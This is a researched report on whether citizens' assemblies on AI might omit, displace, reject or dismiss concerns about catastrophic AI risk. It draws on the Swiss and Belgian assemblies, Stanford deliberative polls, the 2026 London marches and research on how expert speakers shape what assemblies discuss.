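# Could citizens' assemblies on AI undercut the case for acting on catastrophic risk?

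## What is the worry, and who has voiced it?

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations, usually to a government. France held one on climate policy, and since 2025 campaigners, universities and think tanks have proposed assemblies on artificial intelligence. Some of the interest comes from people who think the most capable AI systems could do very great harm, by escaping human control or helping someone kill on a mass scale, and who believe the public largely agrees with them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more capable systems, claimed in its invitation to a London march that very few people favour the present AI race.

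An assembly could test that belief and reach a conclusion the campaigners do not want. Its members might care more about jobs, bias, privacy or national competitiveness than about catastrophic risk. They might vote against a halt, or decide that ministers should not spend time on the risk of human extinction. Opponents of action on catastrophic risk could then point to a group of ordinary people who had heard the evidence and were not persuaded.

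### How an assembly works, and what it is not

The sponsor, who pays for the assembly, sets its remit, which is the question members must answer and the limits on their answer. The sponsor often has a separate convenor run the assembly. Organisers choose members by lottery, a method called sortition. They typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households, then hold a second draw among those who say yes, so that the final group matches the population on age, sex, education and similar traits. The match is imperfect because people who do not want to spend several weekends on the subject have already dropped out. Paying members for their time brings some of them back.

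Members then hear from experts and interested parties, question them and, in many assemblies, ask for speakers of their own choosing. They talk in small groups with a facilitator, draft recommendations and vote. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, says in *AI governance* that the aim is common ground among a supermajority. The sponsor receives a report with the recommendations and votes, and is normally free to ignore it.

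Polling is much quicker than a citizens' assembly. Pollsters ask a large sample for its current views, with no evidence or discussion. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. That result records how people felt, but it cannot show what they would recommend after three weekends with experts. A deliberative poll is closer to an assembly. Researchers survey a random sample, give it balanced briefings and time to talk, and survey it again, usually alongside a control group that gets neither. This measures how individual opinions change, and participants don't have to agree on a text.

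An open meeting of activists may use the same small tables and facilitators as a citizens' assembly, but its participants chose to come, so its conclusions show what those activists think. An assembly's verdict is presented as the view of people who resemble the wider public and understand the subject. That is why advocates want one on their side, and why an unwelcome verdict would be hard to dismiss.

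### What advocates of action want

The people such a verdict could hurt want different things. Many want an authority that tests models before release and can block dangerous ones. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that British regulators lack both powers, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Others want binding international rules. Nobel laureates and former heads of state have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose organisers argue that governments have agreed on such rules before when inaction looked catastrophic.

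The most far-reaching proposal is a pause, which would halt the development of more capable frontier AI until developers meet stated safety conditions. For now, PauseAI asks only that the heads of AI companies support a pause "in principle", meaning that each would stop if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors monitored both companies and countries. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support that.

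These differences affect how to interpret an assembly's result. Members who reject a pause may still want compulsory testing, and that result would not be a defeat for a campaigner who had only ever asked for testing.

### Four unwelcome outcomes

An assembly can disappoint these advocates in four ways, and the examples that follow are invented.

*Omission* means that the assembly says nothing about frontier risk, the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems. For example, members asked how AI should serve the country might make forty recommendations on schools, hospitals and data protection without mentioning those systems. *Displacement* means that the assembly includes frontier risk but ranks other concerns above it. Members might place "keeping powerful AI under human control" nineteenth on a list of twenty priorities, well below retraining for displaced workers. *Rejection*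 means that the assembly considers a pause or a similar measure and votes against it. For example, 62 of 100 members might oppose a halt because they expect other countries to carry on. *Dismissal* means that the assembly concludes that the danger itself is not credible. Members might write that human extinction from AI is science fiction and advise the government to spend nothing on it.

Omission does the least direct damage, since it gives opponents no sentence to quote. It may also mean very little. If the sponsor asked only about AI in hospitals, no one should expect the assembly to mention extinction. If the question was broad, the omission is more awkward, because an official can say that the public had the chance to raise extinction and raised other things. Displacement gives that official a ranking with other concerns at the top, though those concerns may call for some of the same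 rules that safety advocates want.

People can reject one remedy, such as a pause, and still accept that the danger is real. Dismissing the danger is usually worse for advocates, because the arguments for testing, binding rules and a pause all depend on the danger being real. But if a government had promised to follow an assembly's recommendations, a rejection would do more harm to the campaign for a pause than a dismissive paragraph in an advisory report that ministers ignored.

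### Who has raised it

Little has been written about this worry, and most of it comes from people already close to AI safety work. The clearest statement dates from February 2025, when the French organisation Missions Publiques and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* describes the goal as a continuous worldwide consultation on AI. A supporter of AI safety work responded to the launch with a public warning to fellow advocates.

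The writer had looked at the programme and speakers of a pilot event in Paris and found only vague references to safety. They expected most assemblies outside the United States and Britain to dilute the subject until it more or less vanished. They also didn't expect governments to commit to much, given how France had treated its climate assembly. The writer thought the damage would come through reputation, because an assembly's conclusions can raise or lower the credibility of AI safety among decision-makers, and an early verdict might be hard to change.

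The fear is that assemblies would leave out extinction risk or let other topics displace it, not that members would laugh at it. The writer reported from personal experience that people in an assembly discuss the risk without much difficulty. If that is right, the problem lies in the agenda and the choice of speakers, which organisers control. The warning is limited as evidence, because the writer wrote it in a hurry, claimed no expertise in AI safety and was guessing about assemblies that did not yet exist. Nobody argued with it, and the only reader who replied asked where and when the assemblies would meet.

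A participant in an online discussion of the demand for assemblies whose decisions bind the government raised a harsher objection. They thought such assemblies would probably end in disaster, because much of the public has been badly wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another participant answered that this confuses an assembly with a poll, since members study the question in depth, hear experts and are paid for their time. That is a good reason to expect members to know more than survey respondents, but it doesn't guarantee that they would reach the conclusions safety advocates want.

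Other advocates think an unwelcome verdict would be informative. In a discussion of whether a large charitable funder should let an assembly allocate its spending on existential risk, one commenter argued that people with strong reasons for unusual beliefs ought to be able to convince a random group of citizens. If they could not, the fault might lie with the citizens, the explanation or the beliefs, and the commenter doubted that it lay with the citizens. On this view, a movement that avoids assemblies for fear of an unwelcome verdict is declining to check its own reasoning. The argument is weaker if the members never heard the case properly, as predicted in the February 2025 warning.

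Much then depends on which questions an assembly is fit to answer. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and well suited to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Its author considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, the author would have citizens set limits in advance on what officials may do.

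The essay does not discuss extinction, but its division bears on the four outcomes. A vote against a pause is largely a judgement about acceptable risk and cost, so by this standard even people who dislike it should respect it. A finding that extinction risk is unfounded looks much more like a technical diagnosis. The division is not sharp, since citizens have to decide in any case how far to trust experts who disagree with one another.

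The political theorist Hélène Landemore takes nearly the opposite view. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that slogans will not slow the development of dangerously powerful AI, but that a citizens' assembly could, provided it reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Campaign groups such as PauseAI would not be able to steer such an assembly either.

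### The London march and the demand for binding assemblies

The question became practical on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI UK marched through London beside a group that wants citizens' assemblies to have the last word on AI. The route ran from OpenAI's office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported about 300 at the peak and an organisers' figure of 500 for the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) gave a figure of "thousands", which is inconsistent with both reports.

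PauseAI UK's main partner was Pull the Plug, a group only a few months old. According to Transformer, its founders are Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. On its home page, Pull the Plug calls on the British government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI, and says it will set up its own assembly if ministers listen to lobbyists instead. The harms it lists are lost jobs, artists' work copied without permission or payment, teenagers confiding in chatbots, and discrimination by systems used in government and policing. One sentence mentions experts' fears about what would happen if AI "goes rogue". Lurken told Transformer that the most extreme scenarios were less likely but very serious, and that nobody had to choose between them and present harms.

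Assemble, another member of the coalition, promotes citizens' assemblies as a form of democratic representation whatever the subject. PauseAI UK wants a particular result, a global pause on frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition's statement to the government called for both binding assemblies and a global pause. These demands can conflict, because if ministers granted binding assemblies, the pause would depend on how the members voted. PauseAI UK would then have helped to create a body with the authority to reject its main demand.

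Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, had noticed a related unease before the march. In a 4 February 2026 post in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, he observed that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings once they must work with groups that do not emphasise existential risk. His answer was to keep a separate sign-up page and separate demands. There was also discomfort on the other side. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher objected to the "doomer" rhetoric and thought it hyped the technology.

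After the march, people met in a Bloomsbury church for what PauseAI called a "citizens' assembly-style gathering". Participants were not chosen by lottery. Pull the Plug's sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, promised a space for everyone to discuss the world they wanted, with free food and hot drinks. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, Assemble ran the gathering and dozens of people attended.

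People sat at about a dozen tables, each with a facilitator, and discussed what worried them about AI and what anyone should do about it. One person from each table then reported to the room, and someone summed up the reports. A participant who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone recalled that three people at his table were worried mainly about extinction and three mainly about other things. The table's spokesperson mentioned extinction first, then a long list of other concerns, and so did the person who summed up the reports. Another table's spokesperson said its members all agreed on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

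That is displacement on a small scale, or something close to it, in a room where many had marched with PauseAI. But it is one man's recollection, and he says he had mostly stopped listening before the end. A room of activists is also not evidence of how a representative group would rank the same concerns. Another marcher, who had to leave before the gathering began, replied to his account that drawing an assembly from protesters defeats the purpose.

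In Extinction Rebellion's account of the day, a volunteer with the group reports hearing marchers speak of "a loss of control". There the phrase meant that AI systems were arriving in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked the public. In AI safety it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A smaller worry, then, is that an assembly could put loss of control near the top of its report in the first sense.

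PauseAI UK organised a march to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported placards about extinction and artificial general intelligence, and marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* asked for a moratorium or an immediate pause. Interest in assemblies has spread well beyond the marchers. A petition for an urgent national assembly on AI, with every recommendation enacted, closed in September 2025 with only 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Since then, the Citizens' Track on AI has begun a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and a report that the Edinburgh Futures Institute publicised recommends a permanent UK assembly on AI and society.

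Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI Bill to prohibit certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, with the details to be settled after a public consultation. The committee did not say that the consultation should be a citizens' assembly, but if ministers chose that format, its members would be advising on the measure that safety campaigners most want.

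## What have citizens' assemblies on AI asked for, and where did loss of control rank?

So far, citizens' assemblies on AI have asked for help for workers, better teaching, labels on AI-generated content, protection of personal data and human control over important decisions. They have said very little about frontier risk. But their sponsors never asked them about it directly, and some assemblies had remits so narrow that it could hardly have come up. This section therefore takes the assemblies one at a time, starting with Switzerland, where the organisers published an unusually full record.

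### The Swiss assembly and the people in it

In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at the AI Center of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, a Swiss association specialising in this kind of lottery-based deliberation, designed the process and ran the sessions. Most of what follows comes from the final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), which also covers a survey the organisers carried out beforehand.

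The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age group and sex. The organisers sent each one a questionnaire on AI and asked whether the recipient would give up two weekends. About 10 per cent, 734 people, answered, and 177 of those were willing and available. The organisers chose 40 members from the 177 in a weighted draw, with targets for age, sex, education and political position, and drew replacements for anyone who declined.

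Volunteers were more likely than respondents overall to have a degree (49.2 against 44.0 per cent) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (6.8 against 11.2 per cent). The draw partly corrected this. Of the forty, 37.5 per cent had a degree, and 8.1 per cent of those who gave a political position were on the right, with an average almost exactly in the centre. The draw could not correct for a lack of interest in AI, and the organisers suspect that some people ignored the letter because the subject seemed technical and unfamiliar. They also set no target for attitudes to AI, so the forty may have been more or less worried about it than the 734. The final report has no separate figures for the forty's opinions before they met.

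### What people feared before anyone deliberated

The organisers asked the 734 respondents how concerned they were about six possible problems. The risk that AI systems may become too powerful or uncontrollable ranked fourth, with 63 per cent very or extremely concerned. Malicious uses such as hacking (81 per cent), deepfakes and disinformation (77 per cent) and loss of privacy (65 per cent) ranked higher. Job losses (59 per cent) and biased decisions (50 per cent) ranked lower.

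The worry closest to loss of control came fourth out of six, at 63 per cent, behind privacy at 65 and ahead of job losses at 59. The organisers' own summaries left it out. The executive summary lists malicious uses, deepfakes, privacy and job losses, and the EPFL AI Center's news article, *AI, good servant, bad master*, also goes straight from privacy to jobs. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, and the article does include a related figure on policy priorities. But a minister who read only the summary would not learn that nearly two thirds of respondents feared uncontrollable AI.

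The organisers asked what Switzerland should put first in its AI policy and let people choose up to two answers from a list. In the final report, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 per cent of all the choices made. About two in five people chose it, since most people made two choices.

The conversion uses the figures for privacy, which made up 36.4 per cent of choices and was chosen by 68 per cent of respondents. Dividing 68 by 36.4 gives about 1.87 choices per person. Multiplying 21.3 by 1.87 gives 39.8, which matches the news article's 40 per cent after rounding.

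| Priority for Swiss AI policy | Share of choices | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | 68% |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | 41% |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | 40% |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% | 17% |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | 12% |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | 10% |

The centre published the first three shares of respondents, and the other three come from the same multiplication. Dangerous AI ranked well ahead of jobs on this measure and missed second place by fewer than ten of roughly 1,370 choices.

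Safety advocates should still be careful with the 40 per cent, because "uncontrolled" can mean that no authority regulates a system, and "dangerous" can cover a fraudster with a voice-cloning tool. Respondents also picked the answer from a list, which is easier than thinking of it themselves. Their answers on who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI are awkward for people who want binding international rules. Only 7 per cent chose international organisations, while 31 per cent chose the Swiss government and 27 per cent did not know.

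### From eight issues to five

Members spent much of the first day getting to know one another and agreeing rules for discussion. Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, then introduced AI, covering its history, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation with the group. On the second day, Salathé spoke alongside Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++ about the transition AI is bringing.

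The organisers do not list loss of control among the topics, and they name no speaker invited to talk about it. Members may have raised it in questions or in their small-group discussions, which were confidential.

After the hearings, the groups wrote down the issues that mattered to them, presented them to the whole assembly and held a preference vote. That left eight clusters of issues at the end of the first weekend. Two weeks later, each group had to choose the five most important clusters and give its reasons. Groups could also propose merging closely linked clusters. The assembly then merged some clusters into others and set one aside as a separate theme, though parts of it could reappear under other headings. If five clusters remained, two must have been merged into others.

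The organisers do not identify the cluster that members set aside. Even in the French text, which is the version members formally approved, EPFL AI Center calls it only "un enjeu" (an issue). The answer, which someone who attended could supply, would change how to classify the result. If the discarded cluster was about uncontrollable AI, then members weighed the danger and decided that five other issues mattered more, which is displacement. If it was about, say, the environment, which also has no heading of its own among the final five, loss of control may never have reached the list of eight.

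### What the forty asked for

The five surviving issues were the role of the state, access and education, the world of work, the traceability of content, and responsible practices. For each issue, members drafted some proposals for society at large and others for politicians. The organisers count twenty proposals, although the printed list has nineteen.

Members wanted a national AI strategy and a new federal office to define and carry it out, in keeping with human rights and Swiss values such as neutrality and diplomacy. They wanted citizens' assemblies, audits and expert commissions to check that the strategy was working. They also wanted lasting public funding for AI research and development in Switzerland, and their examples of recipients included EPFL, their host.

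On education, members wanted schools, libraries and the media to explain AI, expert teams to advise the public, and care for people who become dependent on it. They also asked for more funding for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people would keep meeting in person. For workers, they proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, retraining paid for partly by unions and employers' bodies, and an unemployment insurance system adapted to AI.

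On traceability, members proposed a Swiss label certifying that a work was made by a human, a right for authors to refuse to let AI use or modify their work, and stronger copyright. On responsible practices, they asked for lessons from childhood on data protection and scams, legislation with an independent body to audit AI tools against ethical criteria, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

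None of these proposals mentions loss of control, extinction or systems more capable than today's. The audit body comes closest, since a safety regulator would need something like it, but members had data protection and the reliability of online tools in mind and did not ask it to test the most capable models before release. The cybercrime task force would address malicious use, the greatest fear in the survey, but only in the form of fraud and hacking.

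Forty informed citizens asked for more money for scouts and never mentioned AI escaping human control. An official could use this fact to play down frontier risk, but would be leaving out that the format kept only a few proposals under each heading, and that 63 per cent of the people from whom the organisers drew the forty had called uncontrollable AI a serious worry.

### The preamble and the exit survey

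The final report opens with a preamble that the organisers compiled from members' closing remarks. Members thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and called on the authorities to act without delay. They did not support AI making decisions in their place, a view they expressed as "AI, good servant, bad master", so they asked for limits on the capacity of AI systems to decide autonomously.

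Taken literally, the preamble's call for a limit on autonomous decision-making is a strong demand that many people who worry about loss of control would support. But the paragraphs around it are about other things, such as dependency among the young, keeping human friends and being free not to use AI at all. In its news article, the centre interprets the demand as a wish that AI should not make decisions in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency. Members seem to have had in mind people handing over too many choices to machines, rather than machines that nobody can stop, and no proposal turns the demand into a rule for such machines. On the published evidence, the Swiss assembly omitted loss of control. Safety advocates could fairly cite the preamble, as long as they explained what it was about.

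Thirty-nine of the forty members filled in a questionnaire at the end. They rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11 and that of the facilitators at 10.1. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The organisers describe this shift as statistically significant but don't give its size in the final report, instead referring readers to a full report on the exit survey on the centre's website. The assembly's page there, EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, has the final report but doesn't mention the survey report. It is therefore unclear how large the shift was, and whether fear of uncontrollable AI fell too.

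Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier deliberative polls also made participants more optimistic about AI. They then examine which groups changed their minds in a poll that Stanford University ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

The Swiss evidence is too weak to show that people fear AI less as they learn more about it. The assembly had no control group, and its main lecturer runs an AI centre. People can also view AI favourably and still want strict rules. Before the assembly, 62 per cent of survey respondents were satisfied with the AI tools they had used, and 70 per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly, so at least three in ten must have held both views.

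### Belgium's panel on the future of AI in Europe

Belgium had put a very open question to a larger panel about eighteen months earlier. While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry brought together sixty people chosen by lottery for three weekends between February and April. The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), records that 16,200 letters produced 1,170 registrations, a response of about 7 per cent. The organisers included extra young people, because voters aged 16 and 17 were about to take part in European elections for the first time, and extra people from poorer backgrounds. They paid each member 320 euros, and only three dropped out.

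The organisers asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it carries, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The question was broad enough for members to raise catastrophic risk. The organisers chose not to begin with a lecture on AI and its challenges, because that would have framed the discussion. Members started by trying out fifteen existing AI applications and saying what they thought and felt. Guest speakers then responded to the points members had raised. The organisers deliberately kept explanations of how the technology works out of the discussions, on the grounds that members' expertise was "social and human".

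The panel produced nine key messages, on work, education, economic power, scientific research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position in the world, global agreements, and human involvement in decisions. Members were especially firm about deepfakes. They were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and wanted them at the top of the political and legal agenda. Members also disliked monopolies, thought a universal basic income worth exploring, and proposed a tax on profits from AI. They asked for a separate citizens' panel to continue their discussion of the economy.

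Several passages raise ideas close to frontier risk but do not go on to discuss it. The introduction quotes a member's poem that sets AI beside TNT and the splitting of the atom. In the chapter on global agreements, members noted that countries have made treaties on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines but not on AI. They wanted the EU to take the lead and suggested that willing countries start without waiting for the others, as they did on landmines. Campaigners for binding international rules would agree with this. However, the three subjects the panel listed for such agreements were ethics (including rules for AI in armed conflict), the climate impact of AI, and social justice, and the list did not include limits on dangerous capabilities.

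Members also worried that global agreements could slow AI development in Europe to the advantage of other major powers, and they asked for a balance that would keep development rapid. This is probably the least welcome passage in the document for campaigners who want a pause. However, it concerns the drawbacks of agreements in general, since nobody had asked the panel to consider a halt.

Fear of losing control does appear in the panel's text, but in yet another sense. Members wrote that because Europe depends on foreign systems, it risks losing control over which AI products companies develop, meaning that Europeans would have less choice. They discussed human involvement in medicine and defence in detail. They wanted people to hold ultimate responsibility in war, but could accept a decision by a machine if people had intervened at the input stage and controlled the data.

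The panel's suggestion that would interest safety advocates most was that Europe should be able to force companies to withdraw an AI system from the market after misuse or a breach of European rules. The panel also wanted the EU to be able to check the data that developers train their models on. The power to withdraw a system would apply only after its release, and the panel was thinking of privacy and European values, but lawmakers could use much the same power against a system that was dangerous for other reasons.

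This is also an omission, and a more awkward one than in the Swiss case, because the panel's remit openly included risks and priorities for the next five years. The panel's defenders could answer that it met in early 2024 and formed its first impressions by trying applications already on the market.

### Assemblies and polls with a narrower question

The Paris event of February 2025 appears to be the pilot that prompted the public warning to AI safety advocates that month. The École normale supérieure and Yale University organised it as a student assembly during the AI Action Summit. In Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, two staff members of Missions Publiques report nearly 70 participants and concrete proposals "at both local and global levels". They do not list the proposals or explain how the organisers chose the students, so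 the event cannot support either side of the argument. The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance planned to follow it with a deliberative poll of 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, who would match their countries' populations on age, gender and education.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run two deliberative polls in the United States whose remits left out frontier risk. In October 2025 it brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that participants considered proposals from a Colorado consumer law on AI. That law regulates systems that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing, and not the generative systems behind chatbots. Participants discussed consumer rights and the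 legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. The results don't show how participants would rank loss of control, so it would be wrong to cite them as evidence that Americans care more about housing decisions than about superintelligence.

The second poll came closer to the technology that worries safety researchers. In November 2025 the lab convened 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, six companies took part (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft), and academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became open to these riskier uses if companies provided safeguards, such as asking for the user's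 approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask about cultural norms to agents that guess.

Requiring approval before an AI agent acts gives people control over a purchase or a prescription, but it doesn't show whether they could still direct or stop a very capable system. The published findings don't address that question, and a forum that companies join to improve their products was unlikely to start with it. However, discussion did make people more willing to hand tasks to agents, on conditions, and that matters to advocates of caution. If loss of control came from agents with too much authority, public support of this kind might speed up their adoption, even though it comes with demands for safeguards.

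The largest panel, about 150 people chosen at random from all 27 EU countries, had the least to do with AI. After meeting three times over three months, it gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, The Brussels Times reported. AI was one topic among many, along with political transparency, social media, inequality and crisis preparedness. Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE* gives the fullest outline of the technology recommendations, which cover reliable information, safe online spaces and media literacy, so that people can recognise manipulation and benefit from new technologies while the risks are managed. Because the panel's remit was democracy, the fact that it did not mention extinction is weak evidence of what members think about it.

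| Body and date | Sponsor or organiser | Remit | Size | Main requests or findings | What it said on frontier risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel, February to April 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | Future of AI in Europe, its risks and five-year priorities | 60 | AI that helps workers without replacing them; deepfakes as high risk; global agreements | Nothing direct; human responsibility in war | Omission |
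| Paris student assembly, February 2025 | École normale supérieure and Yale | AI, at the time of the Paris summit | Nearly 70 | Local and global proposals, not itemised | Not reported | Unclassifiable |
| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | Stanford | Colorado's rules on predictive systems | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado, plus control groups | Opinions on consumer rights and companies' duties | Outside the remit | Omission, set by the remit |
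| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | How companies should build and deploy agents | 503 in the US and India | Low-risk tasks first; user approval and privacy safeguards for others | None reported; control over single actions | Omission, largely set by the remit |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | Concerns, expectations and proposals on AI | 40 | Federal AI office; retraining; labels for human work; audits | No proposal; preamble asks for limits on autonomous decisions | Omission |
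| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, concluded after November 2025 | European Commission | Strengthening democratic life | About 150 | Participation, transparency, reliable information, social cohesion | None reported | Omission, set by the remit |

The table contains no rejections or dismissals, because nobody asked these groups whether to halt frontier AI or whether the danger is real. It contains no displacement either, but the reason is less reassuring, since none of the published recommendations mentioned frontier risk. The issue that the Swiss assembly set aside may be an exception.

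### People who faced the question directly

Two groups have recently considered an AI threat to humanity directly, and both were self-selected. One was the "AI Risk Inquiry" of Project Save the World, a group associated with Peace Magazine. Fifteen people paid to register, studied articles and videos at home, and met weekly for five weeks from late October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a transcript of the last session, in which eight of them took part. The organisers called the inquiry a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but acknowledged that they had not been able to choose members by lottery.

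The host, Metta Spencer, first asked whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity, and nearly everyone thought it did. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, argued that even a risk of 2 or 5 per cent would be unacceptable. Marilyn Krieger, who studies wild cats, thought the threat depended on how people design and use AI. Bill Leikam, a naturalist, wanted caution without rejecting AI entirely.

Spencer later called the possibility that AI could escape human control, and perhaps cause human extinction, the biggest question of all. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, answered that people should be very worried, then immediately turned to the water and energy that data centres use. Leon Kosals, a professor, thought control over AI agents might be the most significant issue and wanted rules on how companies design them. Nitin Sonawane, an engineer, wanted people to be able to update an AI system or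 shut it down.

Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists the group's nine recommendations, which members adopted by consensus. Energy and natural resources come first, unemployment second, and the safety of AI that acts on its own sixth. Nothing in the text shows that the order is a ranking, but a hurried reader could easily take it for one. The sixth recommendation is strong in substance, asking developers to build systems that defer to human preferences and avoid irreversible actions. The seventh calls for global regulation that starts from the red lines proposed at the United Nations in 2025, with monitoring of countries and companies and penalties for those that do not comply.

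The group thought a pause would be ideal until developers could make such design changes, but "unrealistic" because important projects already depended on AI. Members therefore accepted the danger but set aside the most far-reaching remedy. Of the four outcomes, this is closest to rejection, though they never formally voted on a pause. Spencer had also steered them a little by telling them that she had left a pause off her list of questions because many of the people most alarmed about AI had given up hope of stopping it. The result shows that people can deliberate about extinction without scoffing, as the February 2025 warning had reported from its author's experience. It does not show how common that reaction would be, since people rarely pay to join an inquiry into a risk they think is silly.

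The other group was the audience at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that attendees took before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions from the floor. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

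These figures moved in the opposite direction from opinion in the Swiss assembly, where members finished with a warmer view of AI. The two measures are different, though, and a person can like current AI tools while fearing future ones. The Harvard event also lasted one session, compared with four days for the Swiss assembly, and Soares, one of the researchers, co-wrote the book. There was no control group, and 93 per cent of the audience already wanted the risk to be a global priority before the event began.

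## Why do the gravest risks slip out of an assembly's recommendations?

Nearly two thirds of the people who answered the Swiss survey were seriously worried about uncontrollable AI, yet the forty assembly members drawn from them made no proposal about it. They may have heard the case and found it weak, but a subject can drop out of an assembly's recommendations for several other reasons, even if no member dismisses the danger.

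### The question and the agenda

A sponsor can write a remit that leaves out catastrophic risk. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll covered only a Colorado law on automated decisions about people, which is a reasonable remit.

Wording affects people's answers even when the question is open. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, France held an online consultation on AI. Its aim, according to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), was to make AI an opportunity for all while preventing "inappropriate or abusive uses". That phrase describes people misusing a tool, which can be remedied by stopping them. It doesn't fit a system that its own developers cannot stop, though participants were free to write about one. The consultation was open to anyone and was not an assembly, but a ministry could easily put the same words into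 an assembly's remit.

Deliberative polls give participants even less room to shape the agenda. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta, in which groups worked through a ready-made list of proposals, each with arguments for and against. This method lets researchers compare opinions on the same points before and after discussion. But while participants can rate a proposal higher or lower, they have little chance to add one that the organisers did not think of.

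### Who speaks

Members are unlikely to recommend action on a danger that nobody has described to them, unless they arrive with it already in mind. In *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, Müller, Kennedy and Maher measured how far speakers steer what members talk about, using the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018. Its 99 members heard experts on subjects including abortion, ageing, climate change and the conduct of referendums. After the talks, they talked privately at their tables and drew up questions, which they then put to the experts in public.

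The researchers transcribed the public sessions, which included 64 expert talks and 24 question sessions. They used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together, to measure the share of each talk that went to a topic. They then compared this with the topic's share of the question sessions soon afterwards. When an expert spent nearly a whole talk on one topic, the model predicted that it would fill about half of a later question session. Opening addresses and voting sessions had no such effect.

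The timetable probably explains part of this result. Organisers limited some question sessions to particular topics, and people tend to ask speakers about what they have just said. Müller and colleagues concluded that experts structure the discussion without dominating it. Even that modest influence matters here, because a subject that no speaker covers can lose half of a question session.

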